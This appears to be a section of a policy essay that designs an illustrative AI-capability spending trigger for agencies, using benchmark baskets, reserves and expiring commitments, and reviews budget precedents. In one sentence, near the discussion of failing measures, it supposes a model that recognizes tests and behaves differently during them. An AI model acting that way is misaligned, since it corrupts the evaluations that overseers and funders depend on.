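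None of these laws releases public money. If a new model passes a hacking test that worries a water company, the law may require the developer to publish a report, but the water company still has to pay for its defenses from its own budget.

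## What would a proportionate spending rule for AI look like?

An organization that has to pay for its own response to AI could write its own spending trigger, and research on budgets, forecasts and earlier triggers suggests what to include. No published study describes an organization that budgets for AI this way, so the rule here is an illustration with invented numbers.

### The parts of the rule

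Suppose an agency with a $400 million budget sets aside $5 million of it each year as a reserve for AI. It tracks five measures, each scored out of 100: the share of a sample of its own tasks that AI agents complete acceptably, the Remote Labor Index, a test of everyday computer use, a test of hacking skill, and a panel's forecast of the first measure's score in a year. It then follows four steps.

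1. At the end of each quarter, an analyst averages the five measures. Every five-point rise in the average counts as a signal worth $1 million, and a fall counts as a negative signal.
2. The analyst adds the signal to the backlog, and the agency commits 60% of the total from the reserve. If the total is negative, it cancels earlier commitments in the same proportion.
3. Each commitment ends after 12 months unless the agency renews it.
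4. Every August, the agency reviews the measures, the $1 million figure and the 60% share, and decides which commitments belong in the next ordinary budget. It can change the rule only then.

Using several measures guards against indicator lock. The reserve lets the agency act after its budget has closed, and the quarterly commitments keep a backlog from turning into a burst of spending. The expiry keeps a hurried purchase from becoming part of the budget base. The fixed review date prevents managers from changing a requirement just before it applies. Anthropic made such a change to a security standard in 2025.

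The basket also shrinks any jump that appears in only one measure. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the Remote Labor Index score rose by 23.4 points and the computer-use score by 5.8. If the other three measures had not changed, the average would have risen by 5.8 points, a signal of about $1.2 million. An agency that followed only the Remote Labor Index would have received a signal of $4.7 million.

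### A false alarm and a real jump

The table compares the organization from the threshold model with an agency that uses the rule, in millions of dollars committed each quarter. The organization has a threshold of 2.5 and a partial response of 20%. One unit is $1 million, and the threshold applies to cuts as well as increases.

| Signals in the four quarters | Who responds | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
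| Steady progress: 1, 1, 1, 1 | Threshold organization | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 2.95 |
| | Agency with the rule | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| False alarm: 1, 3, −3, 1 | Threshold organization | 0.20 | 3.80 | −3.00 | 0.20 |
| | Agency with the rule | 0.60 | 2.04 | −0.98 | 0.21 |
| Real jump: 1, 3, 0, 1 | Threshold organization | 0.20 | 3.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| | Agency with the rule | 0.60 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

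When AI progress is steady, the agency soon spends almost as much each quarter as the news justifies. It ends the year $0.65 million behind and never has a burst.

In the false-alarm scenario, testers publish impressive results in the second quarter and withdraw them in the third. The threshold organization commits $3.8 million and then cancels $3 million, while the agency cancels less than $1 million. If cancelling a contract means losing half its value, the false alarm costs the threshold organization $1.5 million and the agency about $0.5 million.

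The rule does worse when the jump is real. The agency releases $2.04 million in the quarter of the jump instead of $3.80 million, $1.36 million less than the signals justify. A quarter later it is still $0.54 million short. If each missing $1 million costs $250,000 a quarter in lost benefits, the delay costs about $0.5 million, and the agency benefits from the rule only if more than about a third of such jumps are false alarms. If each missing $1 million costs $2 million a quarter, as it might when attackers are exploiting unrepaired software, nearly four in five would have to be false alarms.

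So a single share of 60% makes little sense for a whole agency. Urgent software repairs might justify 90%, while a reorganization might justify only 30%, because waiting is more valuable when a decision would be hard to undo.

The comparison also favors the threshold organization by assuming that its budget is always open. In the earlier example, where a signal of 4 arrives just after the budget closes, most of the response waits two quarters. An agency with a reserve would commit 2.40 at once, then 0.96 and 0.38.

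The weakest number in the rule is the $1 million attached to five points. If the right figure were $3 million, the agency would underreact by two thirds every quarter, and its spending record would still look smooth. The August review can catch some of this shortfall. If staff have used the released money well and still have worthwhile work to fund, the figure is probably too low.

### When the measures fail

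A basket can miss the capability that matters. An agency that wrote its list in 2025 might well have left out hacking, and the Mythos disclosure would then have barely moved its average. The agency could partly fix this by letting any employee propose an unlisted capability and spending a small fixed sum, say $100,000, to test it against its own systems within a month. If the test confirms the capability, it joins the basket in August, and the agency uses its ordinary emergency channels until then. This restores some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove, but an agency cannot list a capability it does not expect. A security office should also keep its own basket, because an average that includes office work will dilute news about attacks.

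Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. A computer-use score of 89.3% can rise by only 10.7 points, so that test can add at most about $0.4 million to the signals, however much the models improve. The agency has to replace such tests, and it should run the old and new ones side by side for a quarter so that the switch isn't counted as a jump in capability.

Developers may also train their models on public tests, and managers who want the money may pick easy tasks for the agency's own sample. Somebody outside the spending departments should therefore choose and grade those tasks and keep them private. Averaging limits the damage from any single bad measure. The automated judge that overrated GPT-5.5 by almost 12 points on the Remote Labor Index would have raised the average by 2.3 points, wrongly adding less than $0.5 million to spending. Averaging doesn't protect against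 an error that affects most of the measures at once, as could happen if a model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them.

### The closest existing device

The U.S. Technology Modernization Fund already combines a reserve, payment in steps and regular reviews. Congress created it in 2017 to pay for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. A board of officials picks projects, and agencies sign agreements to repay some or all of the money. The fund's terms allow transfers "only on an incremental basis", tied to measured milestones (Technology Modernization Fund, 2025). Project teams report to the board every quarter, according to GovCIO Media's *TMF Tightens Scrutiny as Agencies Prove Modernization ROI*. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs switched to AI coding tools partway through digitizing its forms, so funding a project in steps can leave room to adopt new technology.

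The fund has moved fairly quickly on AI. Its director called for AI proposals in the summer of 2026, and by October 2 the State Department had received over half of a $17.3 million award for AI agents (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). The department had earlier received $18.2 million for generative AI tools, so the agents were in effect a second step. But the board decides case by case and is not required to act on any measure of AI capability.

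The financial results so far are modest. The Government Accountability Office counted 68 projects worth about $1.03 billion by June 2025, and agencies had cancelled seven of them, according to its *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Four of the six finished projects whose savings could be checked fell short of their targets. The housing department expected to save $48 million by moving a mainframe system and saved nothing. Six projects are too few to judge the fund by, and most of the expected savings are due in 2027 or later. Still, an agency should release money for each new step based on measured results, because its forecast of the benefits may be far too high.

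Requiring repayment doesn't suit defensive spending, because a hospital that prevents an attack has no new income to repay a loan with. More than half of the 68 projects expected no savings, and many of those were aimed at security.

The fund also shows where an expiry date does harm. Congress let the fund's authority to make new awards lapse in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to GovCIO Media's *Impending TMF Sunset Redirects Federal Modernization Trajectories*. Congress later revived that authority, and the stopgap of September 2026 extended it only to December 11, as DiMolfetta reported. Each commitment should expire so that somebody has to defend it, but the reserve should last for years, or managers will rush to spend it before it expires.

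Money that doesn't expire each year also remains available when Congress hasn't passed a full-year budget. The Pentagon began its 2026 budget year with a 42-day lapse in funding and relied on money left from earlier laws, of which it had $382 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). The stopgap that followed barred new research programs until the end of January. The current one again blocks new defense production, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). An AI reserve that Congress had to renew every October would often be unavailable for months.

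### Why legislatures hold on to the money

Transfer authority lets officials move money between accounts, up to a limit, without a new law, so it could fund a response to AI without a reserve. But officials often use it up on other things. The U.S. health department may move up to 1% of an appropriation, as long as no account grows by more than 3%. Its officials told GAO that they generally plan at the start of the year to use this authority for regular programs, and rarely have it left for emergencies. Preparing and clearing a request to Congress for extra money can take them two to three months.

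The Pentagon has larger transfer limits, and how it used them made Congress more cautious. In 2020 it moved $3.8 billion to a border wall in a single transfer, 63% of its combined limit for the year, and Congress afterward set lower limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*. By September 2026 the costs of the Iran war had brought the department close to its cap again. A senior Democrat accused it of trying to take billions from medical research, and the Republican committee chairman replied that no money had moved (Breaking Defense, *What options does the Pentagon have*, 2026).

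In January 2026, congressional negotiators refused to let the Army move up to $50 million between purchasing programs before notifying Congress, instead of $15 million. They said the Pentagon had not fully used the flexibility it already had, and that its requests moved slowly because it left out details, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026). They did approve all 13 of the Army's requests to merge budget lines.

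A spending rule might be easier for legislators to accept than a higher limit, because they would approve the measures, the purposes and the maximum before any money was spent. France offers a model. In an emergency, its government can spend up to 1% of the original budget by decree. It must first seek the opinions of its top administrative court and the parliamentary finance committees, and it must offset the cost. Parliament votes on the decree afterward. Nakanishi (2025), surveying such arrangements in rich countries in *Data*, notes that a decree in 2021 reached 0.995%. A legislature that distrusts the administration may still refuse, since whoever runs the rule also grades the agency's own tasks.

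### Reserves that governments empty, or never open

A contingency fund is money that a government sets aside for events it can't predict. Two American health funds show why it matters to keep one filled. The Public Health Emergency Fund, created in 1983, can pay for any kind of health emergency, but it last received money in 1993 and held about $57,000 in June 2023. Congress created a second fund, for infectious diseases, in 2018 and added money every year. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the health secretary opened this fund for COVID-19 on January 22, 2020, nine days before declaring a public health emergency. The law allowed this because it let the secretary use the fund when there was a significant potential for an emergency.

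CISA has a fund with a stricter condition. Under the U.S. Code's *Cyber Response and Recovery Fund*, the fund pays for help with a "significant incident" that the homeland security secretary has declared. A new model that can find software flaws is not an incident, so Mythos alone would probably not have opened the fund. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), a record of the White House budget office's spending approvals, shows that deposits of $19.95 million each from 2022 and 2023 were still whole in October 2025. CISA was losing a third of its staff while it had about $40 million that it could use only after an attack.

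When money goes unspent, governments look for other uses for it. Congress authorized a $30 million transfer out of the infectious disease fund in the 2020 budget year, though the fund had started with only $50 million. Portugal's finance ministry often cuts its ministries' reserves during the year, Nakanishi reports. Ireland dissolved its rainy day fund in 2024 and moved the money to a fund that the government can't draw on until 2041. Germany's government tried to shift €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the constitutional court struck down the transfer in November 2023.

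Reserves can also become too easy to use. Belgium's rose from 0.46% of spending excluding interest in 2019 to 6.2% in 2020. They were still 2.8% in 2022 because the government kept adding new ones, including one for its presidency of the European Union.

A small reserve with a written purpose is less exposed to both problems. PEFA, a program that scores how governments manage money, gives its top mark when spending from contingencies averages less than 3% of the budget (*Dimension 2.3. Expenditure from contingency reserves*). The agency's $5 million reserve, 1.25% of its budget, would cover each of the three years in the table, but two signals of 3 in a row would empty it by the third quarter. To prevent early exhaustion, Hungary requires parliament's consent before its government can spend more than 40% of its general reserve in the first half of the year. Under that limit, the agency could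 have released only $1.40 million in the quarter of the jump, instead of $2.04 million.

A rolling budget would reduce the need for a separate reserve. At the end of each quarter, the organization plans one more, so it always has a plan for the year ahead and the budget is never closed to changes. Companies can do this more easily than governments, whose legislatures vote on fixed years. The nearest public example in Nakanishi's survey is Sweden, which sets spending ceilings three years ahead and leaves at least 1% unassigned for the current year, 1.5% for the next, 2% for the year after and 3% for the third year ahead. On a $400 million budget, that would be $4 million this year and $12 million three years out. The margin is wider for later years, when forecasts are less reliable. That suits AI well, although Sweden designed it to manage the risk of overspending in general.

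### Organizations too small to run it

The office that runs the Technology Modernization Fund cost about $21 million between October 2018 and December 2024, or 2% of what the fund had invested. A town with a $20 million budget that copied the 1.25% reserve would have $250,000, and paying an analyst to run the basket could use up much of it.

Small organizations could share the work of measuring. Federal agencies already share some services, such as a payroll center at the Department of Agriculture that pays hundreds of thousands of employees. A national institute or trade association could run one basket and publish a single figure each quarter, and each member would decide in advance how much money to release after a five-point rise. But an error in the shared figure would skew every member's spending in the same direction at once.

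A town could also skip the basket and instead buy AI tools by the month, test them twice a year on 50 of its own documents, and write down before each test what result would lead it to spend more or stop. This keeps the fixed review date, the small steps and the expiry, and takes someone a few days.
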